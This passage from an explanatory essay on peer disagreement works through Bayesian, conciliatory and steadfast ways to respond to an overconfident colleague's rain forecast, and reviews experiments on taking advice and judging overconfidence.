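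Weiner shows that such adjustments can reach a stable point. If Connie starts out certain of conciliation, her credence in it, *c*, is stable at 2/3, the solution to *c* = *c* × 0.5 + (1 − *c*) × 1. The result differs from Weatherson's because on the steadfast view Connie should now return to her original opinion, which favoured conciliation. In your colleague's case, a credence of 2/3 in equal weight gives *w* = 1/3 and a forecast of about 0.60.

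So the same uncertainty can lead to 0.40, 0.5475 or 0.60, depending on how many times you apply the rule and whose opinion you return to. Christensen finds the mixing itself suspicious, because it seems to move Connie's confidence in the wrong direction. The more likely she thinks conciliation is to be correct, the more reason she has to lower her confidence in it, and the more likely she thinks steadfastness is to be correct, the more she should raise her confidence in conciliation.

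These troubles come from applying the rule to the theories themselves. Applying it only to the weather is less strange, but you then need some other way to decide how likely each theory is. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that you should first work out the best rule you can for handling disagreements and only then apply it to your colleague, just as you would check brakes you suspect are faulty before you drive. On this account, once you have adopted a new rule, the old one no longer conflicts with it about the rain.

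That seems right about the order of work, but it doesn't obviously remove Weatherson's problem. You still have to settle the question about the rule with people who disagree with you, and someone can ask what rule you used for that.

Correcting for overconfidence seems to lead to a similar regress. Weatherson imagines that he is a reasonably good judge of baseball games but knows he is slightly overconfident. If his credence is *x*, the rational credence is *x* + sin(2π*x*)/50. At 0.80, he should come down to about 0.78. But if he treats 0.78 as a new judgement and corrects that too, he goes to 0.76, and further corrections bring him close to 0.50. The only credences he would never need to correct are 0, 1/2 and 1. Weatherson thinks it would be crazy to use only these, since his credence that a much stronger home team will win should be high but less than 1.

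You can avoid this in practice if you estimated the correction from uncorrected judgements. The correction then applies to what your colleague said, and you have no reason to apply it again to your corrected version. A discount for overconfidence can therefore stop after one step because you know what kind of forecast you measured. Somebody who discounts because they doubt the equal weight view has no comparable reason to stop.

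### When your peers reject the equal weight view

Apollo's difficulty is an instance of the *self-undermining problem*. Many able philosophers reject conciliation, so it seems that anyone who accepts it must become less confident of it. That alone isn't a serious problem for conciliation because, as Christensen points out, a true theory can be unreasonable to believe when most of the available evidence is misleading.

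Elga (2010) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that the problem is worse because it makes the advice inconsistent. Suppose a consumer magazine recommends buying only toaster X but also recommends following a rival magazine, which recommends buying only toaster Y. You can't follow both recommendations. Similarly, if you conciliate in a disagreement about conciliation itself, you may come to favour a different method, and the two methods will give you different forecasts for tomorrow.

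Elga's solution is to conciliate about nearly everything except the right way to respond to disagreement. This exception might seem as arbitrary as a magazine that tests every product rigorously but always ranks itself first. Elga replies that any fundamental rule has to be dogmatic about its own correctness, because otherwise it could conflict with itself. You could then move to 0.695 without also conciliating with the philosophers who think you shouldn't.

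Weatherson thinks this is backwards. Suppose everyone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person concludes that it holds four pieces of fruit, and another concludes five. Two other people then disagree about how the first two should respond to each other. On Elga's proposal, the person who said four should become somewhat less confident, while whoever has the right theory of disagreement should not. But the count is obvious, whereas the theory is a difficult piece of philosophy that people often get wrong.

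Christensen also objects that the reasoning that leads someone to accept Elga's exemption is ordinary, fallible philosophical reasoning, and that many excellent philosophers reject the result. To remain certain of it, you would have to think that you were unusually reliable on this one topic or that you had been lucky, and you have no good reason to think either. Elga's proposal even involves giving the rule a probability of 1, so you would be completely certain of a disputed theory while refusing to trust a colleague for being too sure about the rain.

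Weintraub adds that a magazine can call itself the best only if it ranks first in its own tests, and that the equal weight view doesn't rank first when tested by its own method. In *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, Blessenohl also rejects Elga's defence, as well as one by John Pittard. Pittard argues that if your opponent believes in standing firm, you can defer to their way of reasoning by standing firm about conciliation yourself. Weintraub replies that you would be reasoning like your opponent only once, so that you could keep disagreeing with them from then on.

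You can't escape the problem by choosing a smaller *w*. Christensen shows that it affects every view on which disagreement ever gives you a reason to change your mind, including the very modest principle that you should lose some confidence in a conclusion you reached in ten minutes if many cleverer people have studied the matter at length and unanimously rejected it. If you are convinced that *w* = 1/4 is right and your peers aren't, you face the same difficulty as someone who gives peers equal weight. Dixon's *No Hope for Conciliationism* concludes that such views are probably permanently self-undermining and that we should abandon them. But this argument probably proves too much, because it also rules out listening to a unanimous crowd of experts.

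Christensen's own answer in 2013 is that two good ideals can conflict. One is to take evidence of your own mistakes seriously, and the other is to keep your beliefs in line with what you think the evidence supports. Usually you can do both. But if you move to 0.695 because of the equal weight view, and then have to doubt that view because your peers reject it, you may have to fall short of one of these ideals. This is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that either ideal is mistaken, and it doesn't require you to mix the theories and forecast 0.5475.

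Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, considers whether you could keep following a rule that you think is probably wrong. A student called Modini tries to allow for her own fallibility in everything she believes. She meets some older students who think that rational people trust their own minds and ignore such worries. Because they know more philosophy, she modestly accepts that they are probably right about rationality. But she carries on as before, because she cares more about being accurate than being rational, and she expects her beliefs to be less accurate if she ignores her own mistakes.

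Weintraub had criticised an earlier version of this defence. The defence works for Modini because her opponents care about something other than accuracy. But suppose you and another conciliationist both want the most accurate forecast, and you think you should move halfway toward a peer while they think you should move only a fifth of the way. If you admit that their rule is probably more rational, you can't defend yours by saying it is more accurate. Disputes about how far to discount an overconfident colleague are of this kind.

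In the 2026 paper, Christensen agrees that an appeal to accuracy can't justify such beliefs in general. But he still thinks it can be rational to believe in a way that you consider irrational, even without the appeal to accuracy. If he is right, you don't have to weaken the equal weight view just because you have doubts about it. Otherwise, you have to mix the theories somehow, and different ways of mixing them give very different forecasts.

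You can arrive at 0.5475 much more simply. Suppose that last month you had imagined a day when the models disagreed, your colleague said 0.99 and you said 0.40, and had asked yourself how likely your colleague would be to have the right reading of the charts. Based on the general record of such forecasts, you answered one in four. If one of the two readings must be right, your credence in rain should be 3/4 × 0.40 + 1/4 × 0.99, which is 0.5475.

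Giving a peer less weight because you trust them less than yourself is full conciliation in Comesaña's sense, and it also fits Elga's refined version of the equal weight view. It isn't a compromise between conciliation and steadfastness, even though the number is the same. You can tell which kind of discount you are using by what would make you revise tomorrow's forecast. You are mixing theories if you would revise it after reading a good new paper on the epistemology of disagreement, and judging your colleague if you would revise it after looking through their old forecasts.

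## Working out what the report is worth as evidence

If you look through your colleague's old forecasts, you can treat a report of 0.99 like a falling barometer and work out how much more often it comes before rain than before dry weather. You then don't have to decide whether 0.99 is too confident, or how much weight it deserves relative to your own forecast.

Mulligan thinks philosophers should have treated disagreement this way all along. The 2021 paper complains that they adopt conciliation or steadfastness on the strength of a few examples, then impose it on other examples where it looks wrong. A Bayesian asks two questions about whatever the other person has said. How probable was it that they would say this if the claim is true? And how probable was it if the claim is false? You then update like this:

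New odds = your odds × (probability of the report if the claim is true / probability of the report if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If your colleague says 0.99 before 8% of wet days and 2% of dry days, the ratio is 4. Your odds of 0.67 become 2.67, which is a credence of 0.73.

The number 0.99 doesn't appear in that calculation. You would get the same result if your colleague had said "it's going to bucket down" on the same days. The method can cope with excessive confidence because a colleague can't gain influence by choosing a bigger number unless rain is more likely when they give it.

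You also don't have to know why the report is informative. In *A Bayesian solution to Hallsson's puzzle*, Mulligan imagines that you expect rain because the barometer is falling, while your neighbour expects a dry day because he has just seen no rain on the radar. The neighbour gives you new evidence about the weather, whereas a colleague who has read the same charts as you mostly gives you evidence that you misread them. Philosophers usually treat these as different problems, but you can ask the same two questions in both. That helps in a case like the old pressure map, where it was hard to tell whether your colleague had better evidence or better judgement.

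### From a record to a ratio

Forecasting records usually show how often it rained after your colleague said 0.99, but the formula uses how often your colleague said 0.99 before wet days and how often before dry ones. To convert one to the other, you need the base rate, the share of all days with rain.

Suppose your colleague's forecasts of 0.99 have come true 80% of the time. Over 1,000 days they said 0.99 on fifty, of which forty were wet and ten were dry. Here is what that record is worth in two different climates:

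| | Rain on 50% of days | Rain on 30% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Wet days on which they said 0.99 | 40 of 500 (8%) | 40 of 300 (13.3%) |
| Dry days on which they said 0.99 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 9.3 |
| Your new credence, starting from 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The same record is worth more than twice as much in the drier place. This looks odd at first, but being right 80% of the time is a bigger achievement where it seldom rains. (The shortcut is to divide the odds in the record, here 4, by the odds of rain on an ordinary day. If it rains on 30% of days those are 0.43, and 4 divided by 0.43 is 9.3.)

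Easwaran and colleagues make the same correction in an example about friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. The friends all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If one of them reports a credence of 0.8 in sunshine, the others learn nothing, because any of them would say that without looking at a forecast.

Your colleague's forecasts of 0.99 come true only 80% of the time, but you can still end up at 0.86 because your own forecast also counts as evidence. Where it rains on 30% of days, your 0.40 was already a higher chance of rain than usual, so it raises the answer above 80%. If it rained on half of all days, 0.40 would be a lower chance than usual and would bring the answer down to 0.73.

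A perfect record needs some care. If it rained on all twenty of the days when your colleague said 0.99, the ratio taken literally is infinite, and you would have to become certain of rain on the strength of twenty days. An old remedy, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which makes it 21 to 1. With a base rate of one half, your credence goes to 0.93. If one of the twenty days had been dry, it would go to 0.87. These are large moves, but they leave you with odds of about 14 and 7, a long way short of your colleague's 99. (Laplace's remedy assumes that you knew nothing about such forecasts beforehand. If you already know that other forecasters' 0.99s are nearly always right, you can reasonably go higher.)

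### What the calculation assumes about the two of you

Multiplying your odds by the ratio in the archive is correct only if your colleague's report is independent of your own judgement, given the truth. On wet days, they must say 0.99 just as often whether you said 0.40 or 0.95, and likewise on dry days. Upco also relies on this assumption. The assumption is hard to believe when you have both studied everything, because charts that mislead one of you will tend to mislead the other, and a day that is easy for one will be easy for both.

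If you check your own forecasts for the fifty days on which your colleague said 0.99, you might find that you were above 0.90 on thirty of them, and that 29 of those were wet. On the other twenty you said something near 0.40, and eleven were wet. That makes forty wet days out of fifty, so the 80% is accurate, but most of the successes came on days when you were also confident of rain. On the twenty days like today, when you weren't, your colleague's 0.99 came true 55% of the time, so your forecast should be about 0.55 rather than the 0.73 or 0.86 in the table.

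If the archive holds enough days on which you said 0.40 and your colleague said 0.99, you can use the frequency of rain on those days instead of the formula, but it usually won't. Even twenty such days are too few to be precise, since eleven wet days could as easily have been eight or fourteen by chance. You may have to use the larger record and then lower the result, by more if the two of you usually agree.

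Mulligan's 2021 paper goes further. Mulligan imagines two weathermen who predict rain using only the same radar data, and concludes that neither should adjust at all on hearing the other's forecast, even if one of them is the better forecaster in general. As stated, this can't be right for anyone who might make a mistake, and Mulligan more or less concedes that in a footnote. The example assumes that nobody can misread the radar and ignores the judgement it takes to get from the data to a forecast. Mulligan says you should give another person's opinion some influence whenever they can serve as a check on your work. Your colleague plainly can, so having the same charts should bring the ratio closer to 1, but not all the way.

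A defender of equal weight will object that you use the formula to evaluate your colleague's 0.99 but take your own 0.40 as given. Christensen argued that disagreement gives you reason to doubt your own reading, yet here you start from that reading. Mulligan replies that disagreement isn't special in this respect, since a new empirical study can also reveal that one of your inferences was invalid, and we update on studies in the ordinary way.

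That doesn't quite answer the worry, but you can answer it by auditing yourself too. Start from the base rate and treat your own forecast as one more report. If your 0.40s have come true 40% of the time, nothing changes. If they have come true half the time, you should start from odds of 1 instead of 0.67, and with a ratio of 9.3 you would finish at 0.90. Everything in this version comes from old records, so it respects Independence. (It still needs the assumption about the two reports being independent given the truth.)

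### When the bolder report is worth less

The archive may even show that a more confident report is weaker evidence of rain. Suppose your colleague says 0.99 before 10% of wet days and 5% of dry ones, and 0.85 before 30% of wet days and 6% of dry ones. The ratio is 2 for 0.99 and 5 for 0.85. If you start from 0.40, you should move to 0.57 on hearing 0.99 and to 0.77 on hearing 0.85.

Perhaps your colleague says 0.85 after working through the charts, and 0.99 when they are in a hurry or have fallen for a theory. If it rains on half of all days, their forecasts of 0.85 come true 83% of the time, but their forecasts of 0.99 only 67% of the time. No version of averaging or Upco with fixed, positive weights can reproduce this, because they all give you a higher credence when the report is higher.

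If your colleague says neither of these things, your credence should fall to 0.31 on average, because they say something else before 60% of wet days and 89% of dry ones. In general, if one possible report would raise your credence, some other possible report would have to lower it, since otherwise you should have raised it before asking.

You can treat a report of complete certainty like any other report. If your colleague says "I'm certain" before 2% of wet days and 1% of dry ones, the ratio is 2, the same as for a report of 0.99. You would become certain only if your colleague could never say it before a dry day. Mulligan gives the example of an infallible person, who reports 1 whenever the claim is true and 0 whenever it is false, but no finite record could show that your colleague is infallible.

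At the other extreme the ratio is 1, and you shouldn't change your confidence at all, however impressive the person is. The puzzle in the title of Mulligan's second paper comes from Bjørn Hallsson, who drew on research suggesting that abler people are also better at arguing themselves into the political conclusions they want. Suppose you are 0.8 confident that humans are causing climate change, and a brilliant conservative partisan tells you that they aren't. If this person would have said so whatever the evidence, the report had a probability of 1 either way and you should stay at 0.8. A less able partisan can't explain away every awkward fact, and so might have only a 0.7 chance of denying that humans are the cause if they are. In that case you should drop to 0.74. Mulligan admits to picking the 0.7 arbitrarily, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on it. You should move more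 for the less able partisan, because that person's opinion is more sensitive to the facts.

If your colleague said 0.99 whenever there was an area of low pressure anywhere on the map, they would be in the brilliant partisan's position. Their report would be no evidence of rain, even if they were the best-read person in the office. The ratio can even fall below 1, in which case a report of 0.99 should make you less confident of rain. Easwaran and colleagues call such people anti-experts, and suggest that most of us know of a few among political pundits and film critics.

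### A rule with two settings

To use Bayes's theorem in full, you would have to say how often your colleague reports every possible figure before wet days and before dry ones. Mulligan's favourite shortcut is a rule that the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish published in 1985:

New credence = your credence + λ × (report − expected report)

The expected report is the average figure you would have predicted from this person. λ (lambda) is how much insight they add to what you already have. If you had a long record of days on which you put the chance of rain at 0.40, you could plot each day's weather (1 for rain, 0 for dry) against your colleague's forecast. The slope of the best-fitting straight line would be λ.

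If the report is exactly what you expected, it gives you no reason to change your confidence. In Mulligan's example, you are 0.8 confident that a tax rise on the rich is just, and you expect the conservative down the hall to say 0.2. Hearing 0.2 tells you nothing new, because you already knew what this colleague was like when you formed your opinion. But if the conservative unexpectedly agrees with you, you should become more confident.

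Suppose your colleague is a habitual boaster, and you expected to hear about 0.9 whatever the charts looked like. With λ at 0.3, a report of 0.99 raises your estimate from 0.40 to 0.427, and a report of complete certainty would raise it to 0.43. But if the boaster says 0.5, your estimate should fall to 0.28, even though 0.5 is higher than your own figure. Someone who normally exaggerates any sign of rain has said only 0.5, so the signs must be poor. *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma* gives an everyday example of the same idea. When a friend sends you an article arguing for something, you should ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than you would have expected, and become less convinced if it is weaker.

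You can't set λ at whatever you like. No possible report may take your credence below 0 or above 1. If the boaster said 0, you would go to 0.40 − 0.9λ, so λ can't be more than about 0.44. In general, a positive λ has to stay below both of these:

your credence / expected report

(1 − your credence) / (1 − expected report)

These limits also rule out a confused set of opinions. You can't think that rain is unlikely, that your colleague will probably be nearly sure of it, and that your colleague has superb insight into rain. If you believed the last two, you would already expect rain. (λ can be negative for an anti-expert, but in the boaster's case it can't go below about −0.67.)

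Mulligan derives both the equal weight view and steadfastness by choosing values for the expected report and λ. It is often sensible to expect other people to say roughly what you think. If the sky looks gloomy and you put the chance of rain at 60%, then 60% is your best guess at what a passer-by will say, unless the passer-by is wearing a T-shirt that reads "I Hate Rain". Setting the expected report equal to your own credence and λ to 0.5 gives the equal weight view, which Mulligan thinks is right for the restaurant bill. In your case it gives 0.695. Setting λ to about 0 gives steadfastness, which Mulligan thinks is right for Lackey's "Elementary Math", because a colleague has almost no independent insight into 2 + 2. Mulligan would raise λ a little if the colleague were the cleverest person who had ever lived, worked on the foundations of arithmetic, and had just passed a psychiatric examination.

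If λ is 1 and the expected report equals your own credence, you adopt the other person's figure. Mulligan reserves this setting for someone infallible, but it also suits some fallible people. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who pool what they know and agree on a credence before one of them leaves to collect more evidence. The person who stays should adopt the other's new figure, because the one who left knows everything they both knew and more.

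Whenever you expect your peer to agree with you, this rule is the same as the fixed weight and has the same problem with an overconfident peer. It does better with your colleague only if you expected the overconfidence or had a good reason to set λ low. The rule is also linear, so with any positive λ, a report of 0.99 leaves you with a higher probability than a report of 0.85. It therefore can't represent a colleague whose milder forecasts are better. If the archive shows that pattern, you need the full calculation.

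### People who think alike

Most offices have more than two forecasters, who differ in skill and have often taught one another. In the abstract of the 2026 paper, Mulligan credits the Bayesian method with four essential abilities besides handling excessive confidence. It can account for several people at once, degrees of competence, opinions that depend on one another, and the particular context of a disagreement.

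The tools in the 2021 paper show how this could work. You give a more competent person a higher λ or a sharper likelihood ratio. Context changes what report you expect, so 0.99 is much less surprising when a front is already over the next county than when the models give different forecasts. For several people, you add a separate λ × (report − expected report) term for each.

Mulligan explains dependence, the most interesting of the four, with a horse race. You and two other professional gamblers have been equally successful for years. You and one of them pick winners by looking at the horses on the morning of the race. The other uses a mathematical system based on past results. All three of you are 0.80 confident that a horse called Judy's Lightning will win.

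Averaging leaves you at 0.80, since you all agree. But the two agreements aren't worth the same. The gambler who shares your method is practically a copy of you, so you expected to hear 0.80 and learn nothing from it. The one with the mathematical system might have said almost anything. Mulligan supposes that you expected about 0.4 from them, because even a heavy favourite usually has only about a 0.3 chance of winning. With λ at 0.01 for your copy and 0.30 for the mathematician, the sum is:

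0.80 + 0.01 × (0.80 − 0.80) + 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.92

The whole increase comes from the mathematician. Upco would put your confidence at 0.94 after you heard from either of them alone, which is reasonable for the mathematician but much too high for the copy.

The 0.92 depends heavily on the guess of 0.4. You might argue that someone who is already 0.80 confident, and who respects the mathematical system, should have expected it to give something like 0.7. Your confidence would then rise only to 0.83. The example shows that independent agreement should count for more, but not how much more.

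Your colleagues' judgments can also duplicate each other without duplicating yours. Suppose two colleagues say 0.99, and the junior one learned the trade from the senior. The senior's report has a ratio of 4. For the junior's ratio, you need the probabilities that they would say 0.99 *given that the senior had already said it*. If those are 90% before wet days and 85% before dry ones, the ratio is only 1.06. Hearing the senior raises your probability from 0.40 to 0.73, and hearing the junior then raises it to 0.74. Treating the reports as independent and multiplying by 4 twice would wrongly give 0.91. Several very confident reports are therefore weaker evidence if the confidence all came from the same source.

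### Where do the numbers come from?

A fair objection to the method is that someone has to supply all these probabilities, and Easwaran and colleagues show how quickly the number grows. Two claims can be true or false in four combinations. A peer who rounds every credence to the nearest quarter could hold 35 different sets of opinions about them, so you would need to spread your credence over 140 possibilities. With two peers who round to the nearest tenth, there are more than 300,000.

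The number of probabilities explodes when you prepare in advance for everything that anyone might say. With one claim and one report, you need only two numbers about the report, or just their ratio. The regression rule also requires two numbers. Mulligan concedes that filling in the probabilities can be onerous, and recommends the regression rule for that reason.

Even when the arithmetic is easy, you may have no track record to base it on. You can check a weather forecaster's record because you know by tomorrow night whether it rained. But nobody has a list of moral claims with the true ones marked, so nobody can check how often a philosopher is 0.99 confident of the false ones. Mulligan mentions a related difficulty, that it can be hard even to make sense of a probability that depends on something that has never happened and may never happen. For example, it is unclear how likely your friend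 would be to say "2 + 2 = 4" if it were false. The method probably works best for disagreements that are already the easiest to handle.

A more serious suspicion is that you can choose λ to get any answer you like. Mulligan sets λ to 0.5 for the restaurant bill and to almost 0 for "Elementary Math", and gets conciliation in the first case and steadfastness in the second, which are the answers most people already accepted. Someone determined to stay at 0.40 can call their colleague a boaster and set λ to 0.05. Mulligan even suggests finding λ by working backwards from the credence you would want to end up with. In the climate example, you start at 0.8 and expect the conservative to say 0.13. If you would want to end up at 0.9 were they to say 0.8 instead, then λ is about 0.15.

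Working backwards is harmless if you do it for a report you *haven't* heard, because the λ you fix with one imaginary report commits you for all the others. When the conservative in fact says 0.6, you have to go to 0.87. But if you choose λ by deciding where you want to end up after the report you did hear, the formula only restates that decision. The test for Independence works here too, so the question is whether you could have written these numbers down before you looked at this afternoon's charts. If you could, they reflect your view of your colleague; otherwise, you have probably derived them from your own 0.40.

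Lingenfelter (2026), in *When Bayesian Numbers Look Firmer Than They Are*, defends the method but warns that it moves judgement into the inputs rather than removing it. A ratio of 12.7 may be no firmer than "somewhat more likely" if the two probabilities behind it were guesses. He adds that people focus on how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis and neglect how often it would turn up anyway. In the weather office, the neglected number is the share of dry days on which your colleague said 0.99, because people remember the storms they called and forget most dry days.

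Small changes in your colleague's record can change your answer noticeably. Suppose it rained on sixteen of the twenty days when your colleague said 0.99, and that the base rate is one half. The ratio is 4, and you move from 0.40 to 0.73. If two of the four dry days had been wet, the ratio would be 9 and you would move to 0.86. If two of the wet days had been dry instead, the ratio would be 2.3 and you would move to 0.61. Your answer is therefore somewhere between 0.6 and 0.85. That range is still useful because it rules out both staying at 0.40 and moving to 0.985, and all of it is above 0.5, while you started below.

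### Asking for the evidence behind the number

All of these calculations are ways to work out what your colleague knows from a single figure, and it may be quicker to ask. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue for what they call the evidence-first method, in which people pool their evidence wherever they can and then base their credence on it.

In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3, so their average is 0.3 too. But the average doesn't show whether it rests on 10 tosses, 100 or 110, which matters as soon as they learn anything new. Suppose they watch ten more tosses and all land heads. Going simply by the proportions, Ahmed moves to 40 out of 110, or 0.36, while Beatrice moves to 13 out of 20, or 0.65.

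If Ahmed and Beatrice watched different tosses, together they have 33 heads in 110. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, they have only Ahmed's evidence, and adding hers would count it twice. Babic and colleagues think that overlap of this kind is where the usual rules go most wrong. (Upco comes out as a special case of their method, when the evidence is separate and nobody starts out favouring either answer.)

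The method also shows when averaging is right. Mulligan describes an older model, from Peter Morris and Robert Winkler, in which each opinion can be read as a count of heads and tails. The model combines opinions by adding up the counts, which gives a weighted average. On that reading, each person's weight is their share of the evidence, regardless of how sure they sound. Ahmed would get ten times Beatrice's weight, and two people who had seen the same number of tosses would get equal weight.

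You can ask your colleague what the 0.99 is based on. Suppose you got your 0.40 by finding ten past days that looked like tomorrow, four of which were wet, and your colleague found three such days, all wet. If none of those three are among your ten, you now have seven wet days out of thirteen and should forecast about 0.54. If all three were already on your list, you should stay at 0.40. If your colleague instead has a hundred other days, 99 of them wet, the total is 103 out of 110, or about 0.94, but you would first want to know why your ten turned out so differently.

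Sometimes you can't see the evidence. A manager may have two analysts' predictions without knowing what either analyst looked at. Babic and colleagues accept that their method gives no recipe for this case, but they say it can still serve as a benchmark for which combinations are reasonable. You can use it to check the formulas. To get from four wet days in ten to the 0.695 that averaging recommends, your colleague would need evidence worth about ten more days, all of them wet and none of them on your list. To get to Upco's 0.985, they would need about 390 such days. A forecaster who has spent the afternoon with the same charts as you might conceivably have evidence worth ten extra days, but it is hard to believe that they have 390.

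## What experiments show about confident advisers and forecasters

You will seldom have a record of how often your colleague is right when they report 0.99 confidence. But psychologists have often put people in roughly your position. They let someone form an opinion, show them a different one, and record how that person responds. These experiments can show whether people discount confident peers as much as they should, and whether discounting makes them more accurate.

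### How far people move toward an adviser

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again with a randomly drawn estimate from another student and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

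The students moved 27% of the way toward the other estimate on average, so in the earlier notation their *w* was 0.27. The advisers didn't deserve such a low weight, since their average error was about 50 years and the students' own was 56. Yaniv used the correct answers to work out the best weight for each question, and these averaged 0.44. If you treated your colleague as the students treated each other, you would forecast 0.56, and with a weight of 0.44 you would forecast 0.66. (Weights for dates may not carry over to probabilities.)

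In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

The weights varied widely around the average of 0.27. The students gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and about 0.7 or more in 22%. They gave it close to equal weight in only a fifth of cases. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick argued in 2009 that people often choose between two opinions when they would do better to average them. Suppose you think the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and your adviser says 1830. It opened in 1869, so you are off by 36 years and your adviser by 39, but the average of your two answers is off by less than two.

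Yaniv's explanation is that you can recall the reasons for your own opinion but not the reasons for your adviser's. That may be only part of the explanation. In the experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, people tended to average two estimates when both came from others, but often ignored advice when one estimate was their own, which is the mistake Christensen illustrates with two watches. They had received the same feedback about accuracy in both cases, and neither unequal access to reasons nor a high opinion of oneself adequately explained the difference.

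Still, the advice reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45. Most of the benefit came from giving the advice some weight, since adding 0.17 to that weight on every question would have cut the remaining error by only 3% to 6%.

In a second experiment, with 48 people, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each person's own answer. The better-informed half gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close and 0.17 when it was far away. The less informed half gave distant advice a weight of 0.49. The better-informed half were fairly sensible to discount distant advice, because if you know a lot about a subject, a wildly different answer is more likely to be the other person's mistake. But this doesn't justify dismissing your colleague's 0.99, since you have no reason to think you are better informed.

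### Confidence counts for less when it contradicts you

An experiment in Virginia tested whether people respond to how strongly someone else holds an opinion. Thirty-one people looked at photographs of houses and bet between 1 and 60 cents on whether each was on sale for more or less than a stated price. Later they saw an algorithm's judgements and bets, which they believed were another participant's, and could change the size of their own bets.

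People raised their bets by about 8 cents on average when the partner agreed and cut them by less than 4 cents when the partner disagreed. They bet more after a confident agreement than after a hesitant one, with a correlation of 0.27 between the partner's bet and their final bet. When the partner disagreed, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. People remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so they hadn't overlooked them. A separate sample showed the same pattern.

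If you behaved like this and forecast a dry day, you would respond to your colleague's 0.99 chance of rain much as you would to 0.70, since both contradict your forecast. But you would become noticeably surer of a dry day after hearing 0.01 than after hearing 0.30. Your colleague's overconfidence would therefore sway you only when you already agreed, which is when neither of you has much reason to check.

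The experiment probably exaggerates how stubborn people are. Participants could change their bets but not their judgements, which may have made them feel committed to those judgements. They were also right only 52% of the time, so a large bet couldn't reflect much knowledge. People have more reason to listen when a forecaster with a good record reports a probability of 0.99.

### When the confidence turns out to be misplaced

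People do punish overconfidence if they find out about it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave 48 students a courtroom transcript in which the main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. The students believed the sure witness more, except in versions where the witness had got the time of an event wrong, when they believed the uncertain one more. In a second experiment, 103 people first preferred the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, but switched to the other after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

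Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this also affects how far people follow advice. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each guess.

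They rated the confident but wrong adviser lowest for credibility, at 2.23 out of 5, against 2.84 for the hesitant adviser who was just as wrong. On five further photographs, where the advisers no longer stated their confidence, people moved 84% of the way toward an adviser who had been right and 54% of the way toward one who had been wrong. How confident the adviser had been earlier made no significant difference. That seems reasonable, because the two bad advisers were equally bad at guessing weights. The confident one had also shown that "95%" meant nothing, but by then had stopped saying it. (These percentages are much higher than Yaniv's partly because the researchers told people that the adviser had seen a full-length picture, so the adviser wasn't a peer.)

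Sah and colleagues then ran a version with 377 people in which some got no feedback and others could get it only by giving up lottery tickets they were earning. Without feedback, people moved 93% of the way toward a confident adviser and 60% of the way toward a hesitant one, whether or not the adviser was right. When feedback required giving up a ticket, only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever got any, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to get the feedback that would have shown whether it was justified. If your colleague's 0.99 makes looking up their old forecasts seem like a waste of time, that is probably a good reason to look them up.

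Even people who know the results may fail to hold them against someone who never stated a number. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some participants read what the candidates said about their performance, and others watched videos in which the candidates showed their confidence only through voice and posture. At first, about 68% chose the confident candidate in both conditions. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still preferred the confident one.

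A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave almost the same result. Tenney and colleagues think plausible deniability explains the difference, since someone who leans back and speaks firmly hasn't claimed anything that a poor score could refute. In a later experiment, the advantage disappeared when the body language was clearly about a specific performance. So it helps that your colleague said 0.99, because you can check it tomorrow. A colleague who only sounds sure may be just as overconfident and never lose anyone's trust.

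### Two people making one decision

In these experiments one person revises an opinion alone, but you and your colleague may have to agree on a forecast. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied pairs of people who each saw two brief displays and decided which contained an odd target. When their answers differed, they discussed them and chose one. Partners who could spot the target about equally well did better together than the better of them did alone, even if nobody told them which answers were right. But when one partner was much worse at the task, the pair did worse than its better member did alone.

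According to *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, pairs gained only when the weaker partner had at least 0.4 times the stronger partner's sensitivity, a measure of how well someone detects the target. Bahrami and colleagues' model explains this figure. Each partner conveys how strong their impression was compared with the noise in their own vision, and the pair adds the two together. The signals add up in full, while two independent noises of equal size add up to only √2 times one of them. If the partners' sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the result is:

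Pair's sensitivity = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

A pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker member has more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of the stronger one's sensitivity. If their sensitivities are 1 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.27. If they are 1 and 0.2, the pair's is only 0.85, so the stronger partner would do better alone.

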